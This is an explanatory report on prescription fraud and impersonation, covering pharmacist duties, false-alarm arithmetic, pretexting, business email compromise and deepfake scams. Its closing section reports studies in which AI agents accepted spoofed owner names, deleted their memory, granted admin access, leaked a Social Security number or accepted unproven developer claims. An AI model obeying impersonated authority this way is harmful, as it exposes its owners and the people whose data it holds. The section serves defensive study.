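A pharmacist who receives a properly signed prescription for a controlled substance must still judge whether it is legitimate. The federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (21 CFR 1306.04, 1971) makes such a prescription valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an illegitimate prescription faces the same penalties as the person who issued it. FindLaw's *Pharmacy responsibilities* shows that the rules for electronic prescriptions leave this duty in place.

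The DEA moved to suspend the license of Goodson Drug, a Georgia pharmacy, over what it considered years of suspicious prescription patterns, according to Forsyth County News' *Inside the DEA's case against Goodson Drug* (2026). The pharmacy disputes the accusations.

Pharmacists learn what to look for partly from alerts. In August 2026 the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Prescription Alert* (2026) described an organized group that was using forged oxycodone prescriptions in grocery-store pharmacies. The warning signs included:

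- a patient who had never used the pharmacy
- no history for the patient in the state's prescription database
- a person collecting the drug who was not the patient
- payment in cash together with a discount card

These forgeries were computer-generated and printed on prescription paper, so the electronic signing rules did not protect the pharmacy. Forgers can avoid the strongest controls wherever pharmacies still accept paper.

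Erin Hager, a DEA investigator, told pharmacists about another pharmacist who looked up the details on an unusual electronic prescription. The prescriber's phone number and office address belonged to unrelated businesses, and the pharmacy had never filled a prescription from this prescriber. Drug Topics' *How Individuals are Committing E-Prescription Fraud* (2024) reports that a quick web search was enough. The search worked because the pharmacist compared the prescription with information the sender didn't control.

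Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Patients move, people without insurance pay cash, and a daughter may collect her father's painkillers. Telemedicine has also made an unfamiliar, distant doctor a weaker sign than it used to be. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit services for older people, quotes a government estimate that more than 7 million of the 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled substances from 258 organizations in 2024 (about 16%) came without an earlier in-person examination. Many of the doctors who wrote these may have practiced nearby, but pharmacists can no longer treat remote care as unusual.

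No published study seems to measure how often pharmacists spot forged electronic prescriptions. Criminal cases can't supply the rate, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary sale until somebody investigates. The DEA's warning gives a rough number of forgeries that pharmacies filled, but not how many they refused. Researchers could estimate the rate by sending harmless test forgeries to pharmacies that had agreed to take part.

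### Why most alerts are false alarms

Fraudulent prescriptions are rare, so even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one prescription in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a screening program catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

Among a million prescriptions, 100 are fraudulent, and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. The pharmacists therefore receive 10,089 alerts, or about 112 for every fraud the program catches.

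Let *p* be the share of prescriptions that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds the test catches and *f* the share of genuine prescriptions it wrongly flags. The number of alerts per fraud caught is 1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/(*dp*). The table keeps *d* at 90% and varies *p* and *f*.

| Fraudulent prescriptions | Genuine ones wrongly flagged | Alerts per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 12 |
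| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1,112 |

At five minutes each, 112 alerts would take a pharmacist more than nine hours. Nearly all of that time would go to genuine prescriptions, some for people in severe pain. A pharmacist who had dismissed a hundred alerts in a row might well dismiss the next one, much as physicians grow less careful after a run of good AI drafts.

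Combining signs helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose a second test had the same accuracy as the first, and the program raised an alert only when both tests flagged a prescription. It would catch 81 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flag about 100 genuine prescriptions, which is just over two alerts per fraud caught.

The warning signs of a fraudulent prescription are not independent. A woman who has just moved from another state may be new to the pharmacy, have a distant doctor and have no record in the local database, all because she moved. A pharmacy that counted these as three separate signs would overestimate the chance that her prescription was fraudulent.

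### State prescription databases

Every alert takes less work to check if the pharmacist has good information. For controlled substances, some of this information comes from a state database called a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). Pharmacies report what they dispense, and doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient's history. The database works well for detecting a real patient who collects opioids from several doctors under one name.

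It works less well for a fictitious patient, who has no history to find. A missing history can be a warning sign, as in Ohio, but many genuine patients have none either. A group that invents a new name for each prescription also avoids building a suspicious record under any one name.

Kansas encourages prescribers to check their profiles in its database, K-TRACS, for prescriptions they didn't write. A doctor whose identity had been stolen could discover the fraud this way, even without access to the false account. But the prescription would appear there only after a pharmacy had dispensed the drug, and Kansas's records may not include a prescription filled in Florida.

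DEA wanted wider searches when it proposed permanent rules for prescribing controlled substances by telemedicine, but in the final version it dropped a nationwide database check as impracticable. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) instead requires doctors who prescribe under the new scheme to check the databases of:

- the state where the patient is
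- the state where the doctor is
- any state that has a data-sharing agreement with either of them
- any state where the doctor has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription

The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. DEA (2026) describes the database checks and the stricter recordkeeping and reporting as safeguards against diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use.

The new checks will work better against patients who mislead real doctors than against people who impersonate doctors. The duty to search falls on the prescriber, so an impostor can ignore it. From 2028 pharmacies will also have to report data on prescriptions issued under the scheme, and those prescriptions will have to contain additional information. This may make telemedicine prescribing easier to monitor across state lines. But an impostor who used an ordinary registration and didn't mention telemedicine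 would presumably not appear in the new reports.

### Volume and geography

A single pharmacy sees very little of a large fraud. If Magarian's 18,500 prescriptions had gone to 5,000 pharmacies, each would have received three or four on average, and each prescription might have looked only slightly unusual. Anyone who saw all 18,500 arrive within five hours would have seen that something was wrong.

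Hager argued at a health technology conference that the e-prescribing networks are in a better position to see this. She described a fraudulent account in a kidney specialist's name that sent almost 850 prescriptions in 72 hours, or about one every five minutes. GovCIO Media's *DEA Highlights Industry Role to Combat Rising Prescription Fraud* quotes her as saying that fraudulent orders get through because the systems "don't necessarily talk to each other". She called the pharmacy the "last line of defense".

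Checking accounts instead of individual prescriptions also changes the trade-off between false alarms and fraud stopped. One correct alert about the nephrologist's account could have stopped up to 850 prescriptions, which pharmacists would otherwise have had to recognize one at a time. The network would have to react quickly, because at the speed of Magarian's software, an hour's delay would let through another 3,700 prescriptions.

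Hager asked whether companies could "pump the brakes long enough to take a quick look" at suspicious orders. She didn't ask them to refuse every one. Her approach seems sensible because a short delay would harm a patient with a genuine prescription less than a refusal would, so the network could tolerate more false alarms.

However, volume limits can miss forgers who spread out their prescriptions. The Washington group averaged fewer than six prescriptions a day across dozens of names, so a limit designed to catch the nephrologist's account might never have caught any of the group's accounts. The group may have sent its prescriptions in bursts, but it could have spaced them out. A limit low enough to catch a forger who does that would also flag many busy clinics.

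Geography could help detect such slow frauds. A doctor in Ohio whose prescriptions suddenly go to pharmacies in six distant states deserves a call, even if the total is small. But telemedicine doctors legitimately have patients in many states, so the network would need to know how each doctor normally works. A new account has no normal pattern yet, so it needs closer attention in its first weeks, which is also when an impostor would want to use it.

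### Are non-controlled drugs the easiest to fake?

Utah's AI renewal pilots exclude controlled substances, and most of the protections above apply only to those drugs. The federal signing rules and the pharmacist's duty under section 1306.04 cover Schedules II to V, and state databases mostly record controlled substances.

| Check | Controlled substances | Non-controlled drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Federal rules for doctors' credentials | Network and vendor requirements |
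| Two-factor authentication for each signing | Federal requirement | None under these rules |
| Digital signature | Federal requirement | None under these rules |
| Pharmacist's judgment of legitimacy | Specific federal duty | General professional duties and state law |
| State prescription database | Yes | Mostly no |
| Analysis of volume and geography | Possible | Possible |

The minimum requirements for proof of origin are weakest for drugs like Calan SR. A prescription for one of these drugs may leave a clinic without anyone having used a second factor, so the pharmacy can't assume the doctor was personally involved, which it usually can for oxycodone.

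In practice, the difference may be smaller in many clinics. The identity-proofing attestations that Surescripts collects from vendors cover e-prescribing in general, not only controlled substances. A clinic that has already verified Jones for controlled substances would probably let him use the same account for Smith's tablets. A pharmacist therefore can't tell from the minimum requirements how well any particular prescription was protected.

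Prescriptions with weaker proof of origin aren't necessarily false more often. Few people would steal a doctor's identity to obtain blood-pressure tablets, since they have little street value. Oxycodone has much stronger controls because criminals want it, and they have defeated those controls thousands of times. There are no good figures for either class, but a random prescription for Calan SR, a blood-pressure drug, could well be more likely to come from the named doctor's clinic than a random one for oxycodone, even though the pharmacy has weaker proof of its origin.

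Some non-controlled drugs attract fraud despite their low resale value. The DMERx conspirators profited from pain creams by billing insurers. Stronger authentication would only have confirmed that real doctors had signed the orders.

The missing signing rule matters most for AI renewals. For a controlled substance, Jones himself would have to authenticate before his clinic's AI agent could send anything, and he would break the rules by giving the agent his password and device. No federal rule requires an equivalent step for Smith's tablets, although Surescripts' rule against automatic responses still applies.

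### What remains when the account is valid

A false prescription sent from a working account passes many checks automatically. The name, NPI and DEA number are genuine because the impostor copied them from a real doctor. Hager explained that the network and the pharmacy's software then treat the prescription as if it came from a certified doctor. How the impostor obtained the account determines what evidence still distinguishes the prescription from a genuine one.

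If the impostor opened a new account in Jones's name, some of the contact details may be wrong, and a pharmacist can check them against a state license record or the clinic's website. The pharmacy may never have dealt with Jones. Calling a number from an independent source would reach the real Jones, who could say he had never heard of the patient.

If the impostor has taken over Jones's existing account, the address and telephone number are probably correct, and the local pharmacy may have filled hundreds of Jones's prescriptions. The pharmacist then has fewer warning signs to notice, though Jones may suddenly appear to prescribe large amounts of oxycodone or to treat patients in states where he has none. Calling back is also less reliable, because the impostor may control Jones's mobile phone. A pharmacist would do better to call the clinic's main number and ask for Jones.

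The account can still help investigators afterwards. Braman advises pharmacies that investigators may ask for the prescriber's routing number, the message's sender ID and any text message announcing that the drug was ready. These records could link prescriptions sent to different pharmacies under different patients' names. But they identify only an account or a phone, and investigators still have to find out who was using it.

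A faulty AI renewal may show none of these signs. Most fraud checks look for unusual activity, but if an AI system renewed a drug that Jones had stopped, a familiar patient would collect her regular tablets under a valid account.

In a large program, AI renewals could look more like fraud when they are working properly. If Doctronic reached its third phase, software could send prescriptions for patients all over Utah under the names of the company's physicians. A network that monitored volume and geography might flag those physicians' accounts and then have to exempt them to keep the program running. If somebody later hijacked an exempted account, or a software fault caused approvals for the wrong patients, a sudden rise in volume would be much harder to recognize.

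## Why do people act on requests from someone posing as a professional?

A thief who controls a doctor's prescribing account can send prescriptions without speaking to anyone, but other impostors have to persuade someone. They do this by making a request that resembles the ones that person handles every day. In a hospital experiment from the 1960s, 21 of 22 nurses began to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug because a stranger on the telephone said he was a doctor. In a later experiment under different conditions, only 2 of 18 nurses went along with an overdose order.

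### What an impostor borrows

Pretexting means using a false identity or an invented situation to get someone to act. It often happens by voice, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly analysis of security incidents. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon distinguishes pretexting from phishing by whether somebody is interacting with the victim. A phishing email contains one fixed story, while a caller can answer questions and change the story when it isn't working.

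Suppose someone calls Mary Smith's pharmacy and claims to work for Dr. Mark Jones. The claim is plausible because pharmacists hear from doctors' staff all day. The caller names the drug, strength and directions as a nurse would, and uses the pharmacy's line for prescribers. All of this is easy to imitate, but the pharmacist can't treat any of it as suspicious because a nurse who really worked for Jones would do the same.

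The caller may add that Smith is leaving town tonight and has run out of tablets. A pharmacist who insists on calling back might then leave a patient without her drug, so the urgency makes checking look risky without making the caller any more believable.

Psychologists have tested some of these cues separately. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study by Bickman (1974) in which people obeyed a man in a guard's uniform more than a man in ordinary clothes, whether or not he was watching. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. The experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that affected whether they did.

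### Two telephone orders for an overdose

Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) studied this question in working hospitals. According to Simply Psychology, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on duty, introduced himself as a doctor from the psychiatry department, and asked each to look for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg at once, saying he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

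In a hospital experiment, a caller posing as a doctor told each of 22 nurses to give a patient a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses had met him, hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a telephone instruction, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Still, 21 of them began to comply, and only one nurse asked who the caller was and why he was on the ward. The researchers had invented the drug and filled the box with inert pills, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received one.

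In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A warning on a screen might have helped the nurses who overlooked the label, but probably not the others, who had already read the warning on the box.

The rule against telephone orders should have protected the patient even if the nurse didn't notice the dose or doubt the caller. But the nurses explained that doctors gave telephone orders all the time and became annoyed if anyone refused, so the impostor only had to do what real doctors often did.

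Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison with the nurses who took the call is loose, because this group was mostly students and had no impatient doctor on the line. Still, if a hospital asked its staff whether they would fall for such a call, their answers would probably be reassuring but would not predict what they would do.

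Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment, but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and had the caller give the name of a real physician they knew. The nurses were also free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the nurses had been random samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to nearly 100% under Hofling's conditions, and from 1% to 35% under Rank and Jacobson's. These ranges don't overlap.

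The difference suggests that people resist a bad order better when they can judge it themselves and have someone to ask. We can't tell which of these mattered, because Rank and Jacobson made all their changes at once, in different hospitals and 11 years later. The familiar name should have made the order more credible, so it probably doesn't explain the drop, although a nurse who knew the doctor may have felt freer to question him.

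Later research suggests that having colleagues present may not be enough to stop people from deferring to authority. Simply Psychology cites a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug. The clinicians had colleagues with them, but 24 teams followed the order. In another simulation by Violato and colleagues (2022), 21 of 59 students did not directly challenge a senior anesthesiologist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube.

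The presence of other people may even discourage someone from objecting. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study based on written scenarios, found that health professionals said they would be less likely to question a senior physician's wrong drug order when several others were present. They said they would be more likely to speak up if the drug was vincristine, a cancer drug they knew to be high-risk. That fits the idea that knowing the drug helps people object, but the study measured only what they expected to do, and Hofling's questionnaire suggests that such answers may not match what people actually do.

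*The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, reports that pharmacists as well as nurses said the perceived power of doctors kept them from reporting doctors' medication errors.

A pharmacist who receives an order for twice the maximum dose is otherwise closer to Rank and Jacobson's nurses, because the pharmacist knows the drug, has a record of the patient and probably has a colleague nearby. But in both experiments the order was visibly wrong. If an impostor asks for Smith's usual tablets at her usual dose, the pharmacist will see nothing wrong with the order and would have to ask who is calling, as only one of Hofling's nurses did. Rank and Jacobson's results also don't show that their nurses doubted the caller's identity, since a nurse can refuse an overdose and still believe that a doctor ordered it.

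### New bank details from a familiar name

In business email compromise, a fraudster sends messages that appear to come from a colleague, supplier or other trusted business contact, usually with instructions to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses. Losses from business email compromise were 10% higher than in 2024 but 3% higher than in 2023. These figures cover only what victims reported to the FBI.

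In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. It appeared to come from the title company, the firm that handles the closing of a US property sale. The purchase was real, a payment was due, and the company's name was familiar, but the bank account was wrong. Calling the title company on a number from earlier paperwork would very likely have exposed the fraud.

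Checking the account holder might not have exposed the scam, because the holder was a real person. That person was also a victim, of a different scam, and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The FBI does not describe what the city's staff had checked. The receiving bank had already frozen the account after the Missouri case, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the wire instructions. They were fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

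The receiving bank had information about the account that the city lacked, much as an e-prescribing network can detect a pattern that no single pharmacy can. Without having studied the request more carefully than the city had, the bank used this information to question the party at the other end of the transaction, through a contact that the impostor did not control.

Real professionals can also have trouble getting others to act on their requests. In August 2025, home buyers wired over $449,000 after an email impersonating their attorneys. Their real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI asked the bank to freeze the account, the bank reported that the full amount was still there and on hold. The FBI doesn't explain why the attorneys failed, but a request to freeze somebody's account also comes from a stranger. If a bank obeyed every caller who claimed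 to be a lawyer, fraudsters could pose as lawyers to have other people's accounts frozen.

Payment fraud can sometimes be reversed. In 2025, the FBI tried to stop transfers in 3,900 incidents across all types of fraud and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%.

### Breaches that begin with a conversation

Some impostors want access to a computer system rather than a payment. Pretexting played a part in 6% of the more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches Verizon examined in its 2026 report, compared with 16% for phishing. The report lists pretexting as a separate way into an organization for the first time. According to TechTarget, pretexting's share was the same in the previous report, and Verizon added the category because of its role in prominent ransomware cases.

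The 6% also does not measure how often people act on false requests. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorized party obtained data, so the figure may omit cases in which a finance clerk pays a false invoice or a pharmacist fills an impostor's telephone order.

### False emergencies from real police accounts

Technology companies normally give police a user's data only after a court order or other legal process. US law makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In these cases, police send an emergency data request, which the company may answer without waiting for a judge.

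In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged requests of this kind. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts. Discord, a messaging company, admitted that it had also answered one. It had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but someone else was using the account.

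Discord confirmed which account had sent the request, but assumed that a police officer was using the account and that the emergency was real. The claimed emergency also gave staff a good reason not to look further, since someone could die if they delayed a genuine request.

A call to the police department's main number would have had a good chance of exposing the request, provided the person who answered could find the officer or the case. Apple's published guidelines already said the company might contact the requesting officer's supervisor. Emailing the supervisor would be a poor substitute for calling, because an intruder with access to one officer's mailbox may have access to others.

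In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using compromised government email accounts to send forged requests. It advised companies to look closely at the legal provisions cited in each request, because a request from a foreign police force should not rely on copied US law. This advice may help companies catch careless forgers, but it won't stop a forger who copies a correct example.

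### Callers who need a new password

A company's IT help desk restores access for people who have lost it, so its staff often hear from callers who can't prove who they are by logging in. In April 2024 the US health department's cybersecurity center warned hospitals about callers who posed as employees, often from the finance department. The callers gave the help desk correct personal details, such as the last digits of a Social Security number, then said their phone was broken and asked the desk to register a new one for two-factor authentication.

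The help desk asked questions that it assumed only the employee could answer, but criminals can collect such details from data breaches and professional networking sites. The desk could call the employee's number on record, but the caller has already said that the phone is broken. It can call the employee's supervisor instead. The American Hospital Association reported that one large health system had begun to require employees to come in person.

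The impostors then used the employee's account to redirect payments that insurers owed the hospital. The insurers did not know about the phone call that had given the impostors access. A careful check of the sender's account would have reassured them, because it belonged to a real hospital employee.

A help desk can also skip its checks. In July 2025, the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a 2023 attack. According to the complaint, Cognizant's help desk gave a caller an employee's password and reset the two-factor authentication without verifying who was calling. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

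Impostors also pose as the help desk. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on IBM's study of 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff featured in 13% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million. Voice and text-message phishing featured in 17%. The 13% includes other kinds of social engineering, so it is only an upper limit for help-desk impersonation.

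### What AI adds

In the best-documented case of AI impersonation at work, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message in early 2024 about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes generated from existing recordings. He made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office.

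The employee was right to doubt the message, and seeing and hearing the people on a call was a reasonable way to check it. But the impostors had arranged the call. If he had phoned the officer before paying, using a number from the company directory, the quality of the fakes would not have mattered.

A manager at the carmaker Ferrari did better in July 2024, when a caller convincingly imitated the chief executive's voice. According to Bloomberg, the manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the two men knew each other. A pharmacist who has never spoken to Jones cannot ask such a question and would not recognize his voice, so an impostor does not need to clone it.

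In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI, so earlier figures aren't available for comparison. It recorded 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, 71% of them from investment fraud. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise, or about one in 180, mentioned AI. Those complaints involved $30 million in losses, 1% of the total for that crime. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims over $5 million.

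The true figures are surely higher, because someone who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams don't realize AI was involved. But impostors clearly did not need cloned voices to steal through business email compromise, since they took almost as much money that way in 2023 as in 2025.

Fluent text has probably done more damage than cloned voices, because employees who learned to recognize fraud by its clumsy grammar may now trust a message that reads well. AI also helps scammers reach more people. The FBI reports that investment scammers use it to quickly generate thousands of slightly different conversations. A human caller can deceive only one person at a time, but software that could hold a convincing telephone conversation would remove that limit on pretexting.

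Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could raise US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. The FBI's $893 million is a total of losses that have already happened, but it includes only reported losses and misses a great deal, so it is compatible with Deloitte's forecast.

The evidence so far suggests that attackers who use AI still rely mostly on familiar methods. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used rare techniques. That finding doesn't cover telephone calls, and the data end in November 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. But the receiver of a call faces much the same practical problem whether an actor or a machine produces Jones's voice, because in both cases the voice is poor evidence that Jones is calling.

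### Do callbacks, training and caller authentication work?

No published trial seems to measure how much fraud callbacks prevent. The evidence for them comes from incidents such as the one in Oregon, where a question to the other bank exposed the fraud, and from cases where somebody skipped the call. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because a fraud that a callback stopped at once may never be reported to the FBI.

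They do show how a callback can fail even if the receiver uses a number it already held. The call reaches the wrong person if an impostor has persuaded the help desk to change the number on record or has hijacked a doctor's mobile phone. The callback also has to ask about the particular request. If the pharmacist asks Jones's clinic only whether it employs a nurse called Anna, the clinic may say yes even if she didn't make the request.

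There is better data on training, and the results are discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health were sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for one had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who received none. The study tested email, so training for telephone calls might work better, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

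Simulated attacks by telephone and text message succeed somewhat more often than those by email. Verizon puts the relative difference at 40%. The median success rates were 2% for telephone and text and 1.4% for email, according to Keepnet (2026), a training company that supplied some of the data. The telephone and text figures come from only 35 campaigns.

Even the lower rate is a problem for an organization, because an impostor can keep trying until somebody complies. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Training that halved the individual rate to 1% would reduce this only to 63%. Requiring a callback before anyone changes bank details or resets a login does more, since the impostor then has to get past the callback as well as find a gullible employee.

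Caller authentication addresses a narrower problem, the faking of phone numbers. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standard, US telephone companies must now digitally sign calls on internet-based networks so that the receiving company can check whether the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. This makes it harder to fake the number of Jones's clinic, but it doesn't identify the person calling, and anyone using their own legitimate number passes the check. No one appears to have measured its effect on pretexting.

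Rules of this kind also make it less confrontational to question a caller. Hofling's nurses worked among doctors who took a refusal as an insult, and asking the caller to prove himself would have been a personal challenge. If a pharmacy calls back on every telephone order from an unfamiliar number, the pharmacist doesn't have to accuse anyone, and Jones's real nurse has no reason to take offense. However, the pharmacy has to follow the rule even on busy afternoons. If it waives the rule for callers who sound impatient, impostors can avoid the check by sounding impatient.

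## What changes when the sender or the receiver is an AI agent?

An AI agent that receives a request can be fooled by the same false claims as a nurse or a help desk worker. Unless another system has checked the caller, the agent can judge "I'm calling for Dr. Jones" only by how plausible the words are. In a 2026 experiment, two AI models tried to go ahead in just over half of the trials in which the proof of approval was invalid. An ordinary program that checked the proofs stopped every attempt. An AI agent that sends requests can also mislead the receiver even when no impostor is involved, by presenting a patient's remark as a doctor's instruction.

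### AI agents on the telephone

Health care organizations have begun using AI voices for routine calls. KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists* describes products that book visits, refill prescriptions and help decide how urgently a patient needs care. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences lets patients cancel appointments through one. Fella, a weight-loss startup, used another to call pharmacies and ask whether they had certain drugs in stock.

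AI agents are already calling insurers, Guardian Life's technology chief warned in Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). Some insurance businesses also answer calls with AI. The agency eHealth turned to AI voice agents because it was struggling with call volume, Vartabedian reported in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (2026). Both the caller and the recipient may therefore be AI agents.

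Nobody seems to publish a count of these calls. The nearest figure comes from Zocdoc, an online booking company, which says traffic from AI agents on its platform grew nearly 30-fold between July and late October 2026. That growth may have started from a very low level.

Zocdoc now lets AI agents book appointments if they register and obtain the patient's consent first (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). Registration can establish which company runs an agent, but consent is harder to establish because the agent obtains it, and Zocdoc may have to rely on the agent's report that the patient agreed.

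The health insurer Fidelis Care (2026) allows its representatives to verify health information only with a live person. If a clinic had an AI agent call about a patient's coverage, the representative would have to refuse to verify it. But if the voice is convincing, the representative has to guess whether the caller is a person.

Federal law gives limited help. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls. Its rules require such a call to begin by naming the business responsible for it. A clinic's AI agent could comply by naming the clinic, without disclosing that the caller is software.

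### Software that writes to insurers, and software that reads

Many treatments need an insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before the patient receives them. Doctors increasingly use AI to prepare authorization requests and to appeal denials, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI* reports that patients have also started to use AI against insurers.

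Most large insurers use AI somewhere in their business. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurance companies by an association of insurance regulators, in which 84% used AI, though that includes tasks such as disease management programs. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey by the same association, in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. That survey is two years old, so the shares are probably higher now. It also doesn't show how many of these insurers let AI make the decision.

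Medicare is testing AI to preapprove several services. Federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

In ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization*, Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, predicts an escalation: "Eventually, their bot is going to talk to my bot." He expects to use software to work out how to document a case so that the insurer approves it, while the insurer's software gets better at denying it.

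This makes a good letter weaker evidence. A detailed appeal used to take clinic staff considerable time, so receiving one suggested that a professional thought the case deserved the effort. An AI agent can write one in seconds for every patient, including those with a weak case. If it also has the insurer's criteria, it can address each of them, much as the DMERx platform wrote medical justifications to suit Medicare. An insurer's AI system that only compares the letter with the criteria will then confirm only that the clinic's software addressed them. To check whether Smith tried two cheaper drugs first, it would have to consult dispensing records, which the letter's author doesn't control.

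A similar dispute has begun over bills. In their studies, insurers blame providers' AI billing tools for higher health costs, while the toolmakers blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Both sides have money at stake, and a higher bill alone doesn't show which side is right, because it may reflect a more complete record or an exaggerated one.

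### Why a claim of authority can persuade an AI model

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the patient's record and the incoming message as one body of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but the sentence "This is Dr. Jones" doesn't prove who wrote it. A login system keeps a record of who has signed in, and stores it outside the conversation, where the caller can't edit it. Without such a record, the model has to rely on the cues that impostors copy, such as the right vocabulary and a believable reason for calling.

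Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, a chat service and control of a computer, then had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number hadn't changed and refused his requests. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed his instructions to delete its memory files and give him administrative access.

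Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number into the agent's standing instructions. The agent could then check each sender's ID against the owner's, much as a pharmacist checks a prescription by calling the prescriber at a phone number already on file.

The agents also judged requests by how harmful they looked. One refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked for the email instead. The study looked for weaknesses and reports individual cases, so we can't infer from it how often such failures happen.

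Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five AI models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models to devise a test of it:

- Claude refused to set one.
- ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity.
- Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

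The researchers had prepared the answers partly from public information about the models. Hospital help desks made a comparable mistake when they accepted correct personal details as proof that a caller was an employee. The help desks then registered the caller's new phone, whereas Qwen and Mistral denied that the user's new status gave any extra access. A model's mistake about a caller does much less damage if something else controls what the caller can get.

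*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents miss a mismatch in plain view. Nine AI models played customer-service agents for a shop. In 93 tasks, a simulated customer gave the email address of an existing account but a name that didn't match the account. The shop's rules required the email, name and postal code to agree before the agent disclosed or changed anything. The models handled between 12% and 73% of these tasks correctly.

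An agent had to both protect the account and point out the mismatch to succeed, so not every failure was a leak. Newer models may also do better. Still, these agents were given the rule and both names, which is more than a pharmacist usually has when a stranger calls. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a deployed system should enforce identity checks outside the model.

### Does proof of identity help?

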